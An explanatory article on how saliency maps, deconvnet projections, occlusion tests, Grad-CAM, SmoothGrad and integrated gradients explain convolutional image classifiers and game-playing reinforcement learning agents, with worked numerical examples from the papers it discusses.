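# Saliency maps, network dissection and feature visualisation: explaining convolutional networks and reinforcement learning agents that see

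## Convolutional networks, game-playing agents and the ways to look inside them

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into numbers by running many small pattern detectors over it, layer after layer. The final numbers are scores for labels such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine" in an image classifier, and they determine which button to press next in a game-playing agent. Such networks recognised written characters in the 1990s (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). They came into wide use after one of them won ImageNet, a large photograph-labelling contest, in 2012.

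A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the detectors by adjusting numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs are good. The people who ran the training can read every number without knowing what any of them is for. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, complain that much of computer vision uses these networks as "a black box that works". Since 2013 researchers have tried to explain the networks, mostly with pictures that show which pixels mattered, where a detector responds, or what would make it respond more. Researchers still don't know how far a picture of what a network responds to explains what the network does, and the question is harder to answer when the network plays a game instead of labelling a photograph.

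### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, and a colour image as three grids, for red, green and blue. Each grid is called a channel. A convolutional layer has a set of filters (also called kernels), each a small grid of numbers called weights. To compute a convolution, the layer places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath, adds up the products and records the sum. It then slides the filter along and repeats this until it has covered the whole image.

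*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, has about the smallest useful example. The filter has two weights, 1 and −1, side by side. Take a row of eight pixels in which 1 is white and 0 is black:

1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1

At each position the filter computes the left pixel minus the right one, which gives seven numbers:

0 1 0 0 0 −1 0

The result is 0 where neighbouring pixels are equal, 1 where white turns to black and −1 where black turns to white. Two weights are therefore enough to detect vertical edges. The same chapter then starts from random weights and uses a training procedure to find the filter from only example inputs and outputs. After ten rounds the weights are about 1.04 and −0.93. Unlike in this example, the filters in a real network are much larger and nobody knows beforehand what they should be.

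The layer then adds a constant (the bias) to the sum and applies a non-linear function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If the bias is zero, the row above becomes 0 1 0 0 0 0 0, so the detector responds only to white-to-black edges. Without a non-linear function, there would be no point in stacking layers, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

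Each filter produces a grid of results, which forms one channel of the layer's output. A filter in the next layer has weights for every channel and adds up the weighted results. It can therefore respond to a thin dark bar by combining "white to black here" from one channel with "black to white two pixels further on" from another. Hadji and Wildes describe the usual expectation that, in object recognition, early layers respond to edges and later layers respond to parts, then whole objects.

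A channel of a convolutional layer is one kind of *unit*, and the number a unit outputs for a given input is its *activation*. Because the layer uses the same filter everywhere, a channel has one activation for each position, and together these form a rough map of where in the image the pattern occurs. (Some papers keep the word "neuron" for a channel at a single position.)

Most networks also shrink the grids in later layers. Pooling replaces each small patch, say two by two, with its maximum or average, which makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the image. A filter that moves several pixels at a time instead of one also shrinks the grid. Either way, an activation in a later layer depends on a larger patch of the original image, called its receptive field.

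Dense layers come towards the end of the network. Their neurons are the other kind of unit, and each takes a weighted sum of every number in the previous layer, adds a bias and usually applies a ReLU. Each neuron has one activation for the whole image, rather than a map of activations at different positions. The last dense layer of a classifier outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

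A class's probability depends on the logits of all the classes, so it can rise while the class's own logit stays the same. Lowering the middle logit in that example from 1 to −1 raises the leading class's probability from 0.67 to 0.84. A picture that raises a class's probability may therefore only show how to make the alternatives unlikely. For that reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits, not probabilities, to make pictures of what a class looks like to a network.

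### The gradient with respect to the input

Many of the methods for looking inside a network rest on one calculation, which measures how fast an output, such as the logit for "dog", changes as a pixel gets very slightly brighter. That rate is a derivative, and the list of these rates for every pixel is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Backpropagation computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the layers, with the network's weights held fixed. Training uses the same procedure to compute how the error changes with the weights, so as to improve them.

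The two-weight filter's output at one position is the left pixel minus the right pixel, so its gradient is 1 for the left pixel, −1 for the right one and 0 for every other pixel in the image. With a ReLU added, the gradient can be zero even at an edge. Over a black-to-white edge the filter outputs −1, so the ReLU outputs 0, and a tiny change in either pixel leaves it at 0.

Simonyan and colleagues describe the gradient as the best straight-line approximation to the network near one particular image. It therefore describes the effect of small changes, not large ones such as erasing a dog from a photograph. The gradient also measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which can differ from how much each pixel contributes to the score. Suppose a score is 3*a* + *b*, where pixel *a* is 0 and pixel *b* is 5. The gradient is 3 for *a* and 1 for *b*, which makes *a* look more important, yet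 the whole score of 5 came from *b*. Attribution methods divide an output among the inputs or hidden activations that produced it, and they differ largely in how they handle this gap between sensitivity and contribution.

### An agent that sees

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) describe the standard cycle in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent receives the state of its environment and picks an action from a list, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. An agent that sees receives an image, such as a frame of a video game in which the actions are joystick moves. The image is usually called an *observation* because it may leave out part of the state. For example, a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

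The *policy* is the part of the agent that gives each possible action a probability. In a network, it works like the end of a classifier, with one logit per action followed by a softmax. The agent typically picks its action at random according to these probabilities, so if "jump" has a probability of 0.7, the agent will do something else about three times in ten.

Rewards may come long after the actions that earned them, so the agent also needs a way to judge a position before the outcome is known. The *return* from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later ones discounted:

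return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps away adds about 0.37 to the return. The value of a state is the expected return from it, and the *value function* is the agent's estimate of that value. Value depends on the policy being followed, so the same frame has a lower value for a clumsy player than for a good one.

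An actor-critic agent learns both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic). Training compares the return the agent collects with the critic's estimate. If the critic estimated a return of 0.6 and the agent collected 0.9, the action turned out 0.3 better than expected, so training makes it more probable in similar states. If the return had been 0.4, training would have made the action less probable.

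Mnih and colleagues typically used a single convolutional network to compute both the policy and the value, with separate outputs but all earlier layers shared. *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016) describes the small version that plays Atari games. Its first layer has 16 filters, each 8 pixels square and moving 4 pixels at a time. The second has 32 filters, each 4 by 4 and moving 2 steps at a time. A dense layer of 256 neurons follows, and both outputs depend only on its activations. On a frame 84 pixels square, the first layer's channels are 20 by 20 grids and the second layer's are 9 by 9. Each activation in the second layer depends on a patch of the frame 20 pixels square.

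After training, only the policy determines the agent's actions, though researchers can still read the value output.

### Three questions about a trained network

The methods for looking inside such networks answer three different questions, and mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another causes much confusion.

A saliency map, or heat map, is an image that marks how much each part of an input affects a chosen output. Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient of a class score to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on that score. Other methods cover or blur part of the image and record how the output changes. In either case, the map applies to one image and one output, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" may differ even for the same photograph.

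Writers often say that a network "attends to" or "looks at" the marked region. This is a figure of speech, meaning only that changes in the region would change the output. An ordinary convolutional network applies the same filters at every position of every image. The phrase also doesn't refer to the attention layers built into some networks, which compute explicit weights for combining information from different positions.

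*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for finding which human concept a unit in a network matches across many images. The method uses images in which people have marked the regions that show concepts such as lamps, wheels and grass, and measures how well the regions where a unit is active overlap with the marked ones. It was developed because visualisations reduce a network to "images which themselves must be interpreted". Labels with scores can be counted and compared between networks. The scores also depend on the list of concepts, so a unit that responds to something nobody marked will score badly, even if it detects something meaningful.

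Feature visualisation is a way to find out what input would activate a unit most. One method is to search a collection of real images for the images or patches that activate the unit strongly, which are called its dataset examples. The other is to make an image by optimisation, starting from random noise, computing the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, shifting the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeating. The name "feature visualisation" usually refers to the image made by optimisation.

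*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal *Distill*, argues for using optimised images to study what a unit responds to. If a unit's dataset examples all show dogs on lawns, the unit may respond to dogs, to grass or to a brown shape on green, and real photographs will not easily separate these possibilities. Optimisation can, because the image it produces need not include a lawn if grass does not help activate the unit. The article also acknowledges that a dataset has examples ranging from weak to strong activation, while an optimised image generally shows one extreme case.

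None of the three answers shows what the rest of the network does with a unit. A heat map that highlights a dog's head doesn't show whether the score came from the shape of the head or the texture of the fur. A unit may match "dog" very well while the later layers give it almost no weight. To find out, researchers have to intervene, either by switching the unit off and seeing how the output changes (an ablation) or by altering the input to test a specific claim.

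### What a policy adds

All three methods were developed on classifiers, and the same calculations can be applied to an agent. One can take the gradient of the logit for "jump" just as one would for "dog", but it is less clear what the result explains.

An agent's action helps determine the next frame it sees, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next photograph. The examples that researchers collect from an agent's play therefore contain only the situations it tends to get into. If the agent always keeps well away from a certain enemy, the collection may contain no close-up of that enemy. This also complicates experiments on the input. Deleting an object from one frame shows how the action probabilities shift at that moment, but after a few altered actions the agent is somewhere else, with different things on the screen.

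*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they set out to explain: a single action, a sequence of interactions with the environment, or the policy as a whole. A heat map of one frame addresses a single action, but the things people most want to know about an agent, such as what goal it is pursuing, concern long stretches of behaviour. For example, an agent that heads for a door and an agent that follows a wall which happens to lead to the door may press the same buttons in every frame of the game, so telling them apart requires a version with the door somewhere else.

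What matters for an agent's value function need not matter for its action, which the policy chooses. This limits what a heat map of the value can explain, though value is tempting to visualise because it is a single number that rises or falls as the agent's prospects improve or worsen. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The right action depends only on whether the part in front of it is defective. The value also depends on how many parts are still to come, since each correct decision earns a reward. A heat map of the value could therefore correctly highlight the whole queue, but it would be wrong to read it as an account of why the agent rejected a part. The value estimate can also be mistaken,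 jumping at something harmless while the action probabilities hardly move.

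## Zeiler and Fergus: tracing activations back to pixels

Before 2013, researchers could easily inspect only the first layer of a convolutional network. A first-layer filter multiplies pixels directly, so researchers can draw its weights as a small image. In networks trained on photographs, these images mostly look like edges. A second-layer filter multiplies the first layer's activations, so a drawing of its weights means little to a viewer.

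One way round this is to find the real images that activate a deeper unit most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that only part of such an image may contribute to the activation, and that it is hard to tell which part by inspection. They preferred to generate an image optimised to activate the unit, a method called activation maximisation. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) objected in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that an optimised image gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes in the input that leave its activation much the same. They went back to real images and looked for a way to show which part mattered.

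### Running the layers in reverse

Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which Zeiler and others had introduced in 2010 as a way of learning from images without labels. Here the deconvnet reuses the weights of a trained network without any further learning, and runs the layers in reverse order, from an activation down to the pixels.

The procedure starts with a forward pass on one image. The researcher picks one activation (one channel at one position) and sets all the others in that layer to zero. In the forward pass, each layer filters its input, applies a ReLU and sometimes pools the result. The deconvnet handles these steps in reverse order, so it unpools where the layer pooled, then rectifies, then filters.

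Unpooling needs some help from the forward pass. Max pooling passes on the largest number in each patch but not where in the patch it was. The network therefore records that location, and the record is called a *switch*. Suppose a two-by-two patch of activations is:

```
1 3
0 2
```

Pooling outputs 3, and the switch records "top right". On the way back, suppose the reconstruction from the layer above has the value 5 for this patch. The deconvnet puts the 5 where the switch points and fills the other places with zeros:

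```
0 5
0 0
```

This step uses the location of the original 3 but not its value. If another image had produced the same four numbers with the 3 in the top left, the pooled output would have been the same, but the 5 would have gone to the top left.

Next, the deconvnet applies a ReLU to the reconstruction. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that because activations in the forward network are never negative, reconstructed ones shouldn't be either.

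The last step uses the transposed filters. A filter combines a patch of numbers into one, and its transpose spreads one number over a patch by placing a copy of the filter there, multiplied by that number. Where copies overlap, their values add up. The two-weight edge detector from the previous section (1 and −1) had a single positive activation on the row 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1, at its second position. Placing the filter there gives 0 1 −1 0 0 0 0 0, a white-to-black edge where the edge was in the original row.

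The deconvnet repeats these steps layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The result, called a projection, looks like a fragment of the original photograph with some structures stronger than others.

Most of this is backpropagation under another name. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet's steps match those for computing the gradient of the chosen activation, except at the ReLU. Suppose three numbers entered a ReLU on the forward pass, 2, −1 and 4, and the signals coming back to it are −3, 5 and 1. Backpropagation blocks the second signal, because the ReLU was off there, and passes on −3, 0 and 1. The deconvnet ignores the forward pass at this step and blocks negative signals, so it passes on 0, 5 and 1. It has discarded the evidence that the first activation was holding the chosen one down, and has let through a signal for an activation that was zero. (Guided backpropagation,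 a later method, blocks both.)

A projection therefore neither measures sensitivity, as the gradient does, nor divides the activation exactly among the pixels. In a footnote to the 2014 conference version, Zeiler and Fergus report that they also tried using the on-off pattern from the forward pass and got much less clear pictures. The look of the pictures evidently influenced their choice of method.

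### What the nine strongest activations had in common

Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network, with five convolutional layers followed by three dense ones, on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran it on the validation set, 50,000 photographs kept out of training. For a random subset of channels in layers 2 to 5, they took the nine strongest activations, projected each one separately back to pixels, and showed the result next to the image patch that had caused it. The nine pictures give some idea of how much the input can vary while the channel still responds.

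In layer 2 the projections showed corners and combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 showed text and textures such as mesh patterns. Layer 4 was closer to the classes, with channels for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 showed whole objects in varying poses, including keyboards and dogs. Many people had expected this progression, and the projections now showed it in a network that worked on ordinary photographs.

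The best example of the method's usefulness is one channel in layer 5. Its nine image patches seemed to have little in common because the objects in the foreground were all different, but the projections left out those objects and showed the grass behind them. Zeiler and Fergus did not test the effect of removing the grass from the photographs, so the interpretation that the channel responds to grass rests on the projections.

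They also projected each channel's strongest activation at eight points in training, from the first epoch (one pass through the training set) to the 64th. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper layers took shape only after 40 to 50. Training ran for 70 epochs and took about 12 days on one graphics card. Some of the apparent development is an artefact, because a projection jumps whenever a different photograph produces the strongest activation.

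In a separate test of invariance, Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five images and measured how much the activations changed. Small transformations had a large effect in layer 1 and a much smaller one in layer 7. The final output was stable when the object moved or changed size, but generally not when it rotated.

The labels given to the channels are less certain than the projections themselves. "Dog faces" is a person's interpretation of nine projections, and Zeiler and Fergus don't measure how well the phrase fits or report how many channels have no obvious theme. They chose the channels at random, which guards against showing only the prettiest ones, but they then describe only a handful in the text. The projections also come from only the nine strongest activations in the whole validation set, and the channel might respond more weakly to quite different things.

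### How much of a projection is the photograph

The switches come from one image and carry much of it into the reconstruction. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes the reconstruction as conditioned on an image, so that it does not directly show what the network has learned. An earlier paper by Zeiler and Fergus, *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), had already hinted at this. Deconvnet pictures of a network with max pooling preserved many of the image's edges, whereas with average pooling, which has no maximum to locate, the reconstruction had no discernible structure.

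In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether a deconvnet's projection characterises the unit it starts from. They kept the switches from one image and started the deconvnet from the most active unit, then from a random unit, then from a random mixture of all the units. The resulting pictures barely differed, especially in the deep layers, and they concluded that projections are poor direct descriptions of units. Even without the deconvnet, the image gives a viewer some information about the unit, because it was selected for activating that unit strongly.

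They also tested whether projections from the last layer, cleaned up by a standard segmentation program, could pick out the main object in 4,276 photographs. They measured the overlap with the object's true outline as a share of the two areas combined. The deconvnet scored 48% on a standard copy of the 2012 network, compared with 46% for a fixed blob in the middle of the picture and 57% for the plain gradient.

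Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why the deconvnet's projections resemble the input photograph. The average of many random filters that respond positively to the same image patch resembles that patch, because each filter points at least slightly in the patch's direction and their other differences cancel out. Max pooling does roughly this selection, because its switches mostly point at positive activations. In a small, untrained network with random weights and no pooling, the deconvnet turned a photograph of a cat into noise. Adding a max-pooling layer made the cat recognisable without any training. In a trained network, the projections hardly changed with the class they started from.

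This is a strong reason not to treat a crisp projection as proof that the unit detects what the projection shows. But it doesn't fully explain the grass channel, because a deconvnet that only recovered the photographs would also have recovered the objects in front of the grass. Nie and colleagues themselves call the recovery partial in a trained network, whose convolutional layers filter out some patches. Mahendran and Vedaldi add that their projections were less sharp than the published ones, perhaps because they could not obtain the network that Zeiler and Fergus used. The method can still help narrow down which part of a strongly activating image to investigate.

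Zeiler and Fergus also acknowledge that a projection shows only a single activation, while a layer's output depends on many at once.

### Repairing the 2012 network

Zeiler and Fergus had an early practical success with the method when they applied it to AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. AlexNet's first-layer filters were 11 pixels square and moved 4 pixels at a time (a stride of 4).

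The pictures showed faults in the first two layers. First-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and some were "dead", with no pattern at all. The second layer's projections contained aliasing, which is false patterns caused by sampling an image too sparsely to capture its fine detail. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the stride of 4. They cut the filters to 7 by 7 and the stride to 2, after which the first-layer filters were more distinct and the aliasing disappeared.

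Accuracy also improved. The table gives the error rates on the validation set. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first choice was wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the right label was not among its first five choices. Zeiler and Fergus trained every version from scratch.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as Zeiler and Fergus reproduced it | 40.5% | 18.1% |
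| Repaired network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Repaired network, more channels in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |
| AlexNet without layer 7 | 40.0% | 18.4% |
| AlexNet without layers 6 and 7 | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| AlexNet without layers 3 and 4 | 45.4% | 22.1% |
| AlexNet without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 71.3% | 50.1% |

The repaired network's top-1 error was 2.1 percentage points lower, and its top-5 error 1.6 points lower. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the visualisations, because the new network also had a stride of 2 in the second layer, and full connections in layers 3 to 5 where AlexNet had split them between two graphics cards. Zeiler and Fergus don't report the effect of each change separately. The diagnosis of the dead filters is also open to question. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) suggests that they may come from too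 high a learning rate or poor starting weights, neither of which concerns filter size.

Still, the pictures suggested a specific change that improved the network, which most visualisations have not done. The lower half of the table shows the effect of removing layers, which the pictures could not have revealed. Zeiler and Fergus had to train new networks to measure it. AlexNet did about as well without layer 7, which has 4,096 neurons. Removing either pair of layers listed in the table raised top-5 error by about four points, while removing both pairs nearly tripled the error. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that overall depth mattered more than any one section.

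### Covering the image with a grey square

Projections start from a unit inside the network, so to find out what the final answer depended on, Zeiler and Fergus used a cruder method, now called occlusion sensitivity. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square, ran the network again and recorded the probability of the correct class. Moving the square over the whole image gives a heat map, where a drop in probability marks an important region. The method is an intervention on the input and needs no access to the weights.

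Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether the network classified images by the object itself or by its surroundings. In the three photographs they show, the probability of the correct class fell sharply when the square covered the object. One photograph is of a Pomeranian with a ball. With the square in most places, the network still classified the image as "Pomeranian", but when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view, it classified the image as "tennis ball".

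For each position of the square, they also recorded the total activation of the layer-5 channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. This activation dropped when the square covered the region shown in the channel's projection. This is the paper's best evidence that projections show the part of the image a channel responds to, although it comes from three images.

In the Pomeranian photograph, the strongest channel and the classifier both depended on the dog's face. In the other two they came apart:

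- In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the strongest channel responded to text on the car. The classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.
- In a photograph of an Afghan hound with people, the strongest channel responded to the people's faces. The classifier was most sensitive to the dog.

Zeiler and Fergus explain the second case by saying that the classifier uses many channels. The strongest channel may carry little weight in the later layers. Projecting only that channel would have given a wrong explanation of the label, even though the picture of the channel itself was correct.

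The grey square causes a problem because it adds four sharp edges to the image as well as hiding part of it. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges. They also found that the square's colour affected which regions seemed important. One remedy, which other researchers had introduced in 2014, is to fill the square with random pixels.

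In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues measured how bad this can get. They blacked out 16-pixel-square patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", that roughly resemble a photograph covered in black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, most predictions had little to do with what remained visible. Training the network on images with missing patches reduced the problem.

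One grey square disturbs the image much less than dozens would. The square is also the same at every position, so if its edges always lowered the probability by the same amount, the heat map would keep its shape. The map could mislead if the square's effect depended on its surroundings, for instance if a grey square on a car door happened to resemble a window. The tennis ball prediction was not an accident of this kind, since the picture contained a ball.

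The problem persists in medical imaging, where masking unimportant regions can push a classifier towards "healthy" while the tumour is still visible, according to *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026). Mask size also matters, because a large mask may hide several features at once and a small one gives noisy results. For tissue images, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends blurring a region or filling it in realistically, and repeating the test with masks of several sizes.

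### Eyes and noses

Older recognition systems often had an explicit model of how the parts of an object fit together, such as eyes above a nose, but convolutional networks have none. Zeiler and Fergus also used masks to test whether the network had nevertheless learned to treat, say, the left eyes of different dogs as the same kind of thing.

Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each. For each photograph, they subtracted the masked image's activations from the original's and kept only the signs of the differences. They compared these signs between each pair of dogs. Suppose masking the left eye produces differences of 2, −1, 4 and 1 in one dog and 3, −2, 1 and −1 in another. The signs differ in one of four places, so the score is 0.25. A lower score means that masking the part has a more consistent effect from dog to dog.

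| Masked part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random parts | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, masking an eye changed the activations more consistently than masking random parts of the dog. By layer 7 the difference had almost disappeared. Zeiler and Fergus suggest this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

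The result for the eyes is fairly clear, but the ranges for the nose and the random parts overlap, and the test used only five dogs. Position could also explain the result for the eyes. Layer 5 keeps a rough map of positions, and the left eyes tend to be in similar places in photographs of dogs facing the camera, so masking them may change similar entries whether or not the network represents eyes as such. Random parts don't share a position in this way, so a fairer comparison would have masked an arbitrary spot at the same position in every photograph. Zeiler and Fergus left their test out of the 2014 conference version.

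## Heat maps for image classifiers and the test on randomised networks

Zeiler and Fergus had to run the network again for every position of their grey square. The gradient gives a heat map after one forward and one backward pass, so most later methods started from it. But gradient maps are speckled and hard to read, and between 2014 and 2017 researchers proposed several ways to make them clearer, judging the results largely by eye. In 2018 a group mostly at Google tried the methods on networks whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers, and some of the heat maps hardly changed.

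### The gradient and its noise

Simonyan and colleagues write their straight-line approximation to the score S of a class, near a photograph I₀, as:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀

In a linear function, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the score changes when that pixel changes. A colour pixel has three weights, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value. A pixel with weights of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets 0.7 on the map.

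Taking the absolute value of a pixel's gradient gives clearer maps of photographs, but hides whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the maps are clearer because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign, though both are balls. The sign is more informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in the standard dataset.

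Gradient maps contain enough information to locate objects roughly. Simonyan and colleagues sampled the object's colours from the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients and the background's colours from the 30% with the smallest. A segmentation program then used these samples to outline the object. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, this method had an error rate of 46.4% with five guesses per image. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on image labels, without object locations.

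The maps also have bright pixels scattered where a person sees nothing of interest. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that these pixels might matter to the network, but suspected that the gradient was fluctuating too fast to be informative. They took a photograph and a second version that looked identical to a person, and followed one pixel's derivatives along the straight line between the two. The derivatives changed sharply, although the network classified every image on the line correctly. In a ReLU network, the gradient stays constant until a ReLU switches on or off, and then it jumps.

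Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image *n* times and averages the gradient maps M:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. After looking at 200 photographs, they preferred the resulting maps to those from plain gradients and integrated gradients (described below), but acknowledged that there was no ground truth to measure the maps against.

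A SmoothGrad map shows the average sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the photograph. Averaging is sensible if single gradients are erratic, but a tidier picture is no evidence that the average better explains the label. The added noise can also make a nearly white pixel brighter than white, a value no real image contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle to such out-of-range samples, and puts the proportion of this extra noise as high as 12.62%.

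### Guided backpropagation

*Striving for Simplicity* introduced guided backpropagation for a network that had no max pooling, and so no switches for a deconvnet to use. It changes only how the backward signal passes through a ReLU. A signal gets through only if both backpropagation and the deconvnet would pass it on. Here are three ReLUs under each rule:

| | ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | ReLU 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
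| Value entering in the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal arriving in the backward pass | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient passes on | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Deconvnet passes on | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0 | 0 | 5 |

When a ReLU is active and its output lowers the class score, the ordinary gradient passes a negative value back through it, whereas guided backpropagation sets that value to zero. Doing this at every layer removes much of the clutter, so the maps look like crisp line drawings of the object.

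The result of guided backpropagation is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes. For example, suppose one network outputs its input, f(x) = x, and another computes the same function as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). At x = −1 the gradient is 1 for both. Guided backpropagation gives 1 for the first network and 0 for the second, because the signal reaching the second network's active ReLU is negative. The difference between the maps can't reflect a difference in behaviour, since the two networks give the same output for every input.

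### Grad-CAM

A sharp map can still fail to separate a cat from a dog in the same photograph. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that separates them but produces less detailed maps. The method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. The channels in that layer still preserve position, but they respond to larger and more meaningful patterns than single pixels.

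Let *y* be the logit of the class, Aᵏ the grid of activations of channel *k*, and *Z* the number of positions in the grid. Grad-CAM first gives each channel one weight, the average of its gradient over all positions, and then adds up the weighted grids:

weight of channel k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ(i, j), summed over all positions (i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU( Σ weightₖ × Aᵏ(i, j) ), summed over all channels k

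Suppose one channel has an activation of 4 in the top-left corner and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 3 in the bottom-right corner and a weight of −1. The sum is 2 in the top left and −3 in the bottom right. The final ReLU turns the −3 into 0, so the map shows only evidence for the class. The averaging also loses information, since a channel that raises the score in one place and lowers it equally in another gets a weight of zero and adds nothing to the map.

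In VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer network, the map has only 14 by 14 cells, so it can show that the cat's side of the picture matters, but not whether the cat's stripes or ears do. Selvaraju and colleagues add detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map, and call the product guided Grad-CAM.

The Grad-CAM paper compared its maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs, to test whether the regions Grad-CAM marked were the ones whose removal changed the score. The rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better than guided backpropagation, but a correlation of about 0.25 is still weak agreement between two kinds of map that people commonly read in the same way.

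Selvaraju and colleagues' most useful result concerns a network they trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same. After retraining, accuracy rose to 90%, which together with the image counts confirmed that the original network had been using gender.

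Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still marked the right animals, which they present as robustness. The result also means that a map for "boxer" can look reasonable when the network has all but ruled out a boxer, so the map can't explain the network's answer.

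### Integrated gradients

Gradients can be zero even when the output depends on the input, which is a more basic fault than noise. Consider f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to argue for comparing the input with a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of information. For photographs they suggest a black image.

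Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by how far each pixel has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, this means averaging the gradients for 20 to 300 images between a black image and the photograph. For the flat function above, the slope is 1 over the first half of the range from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1.

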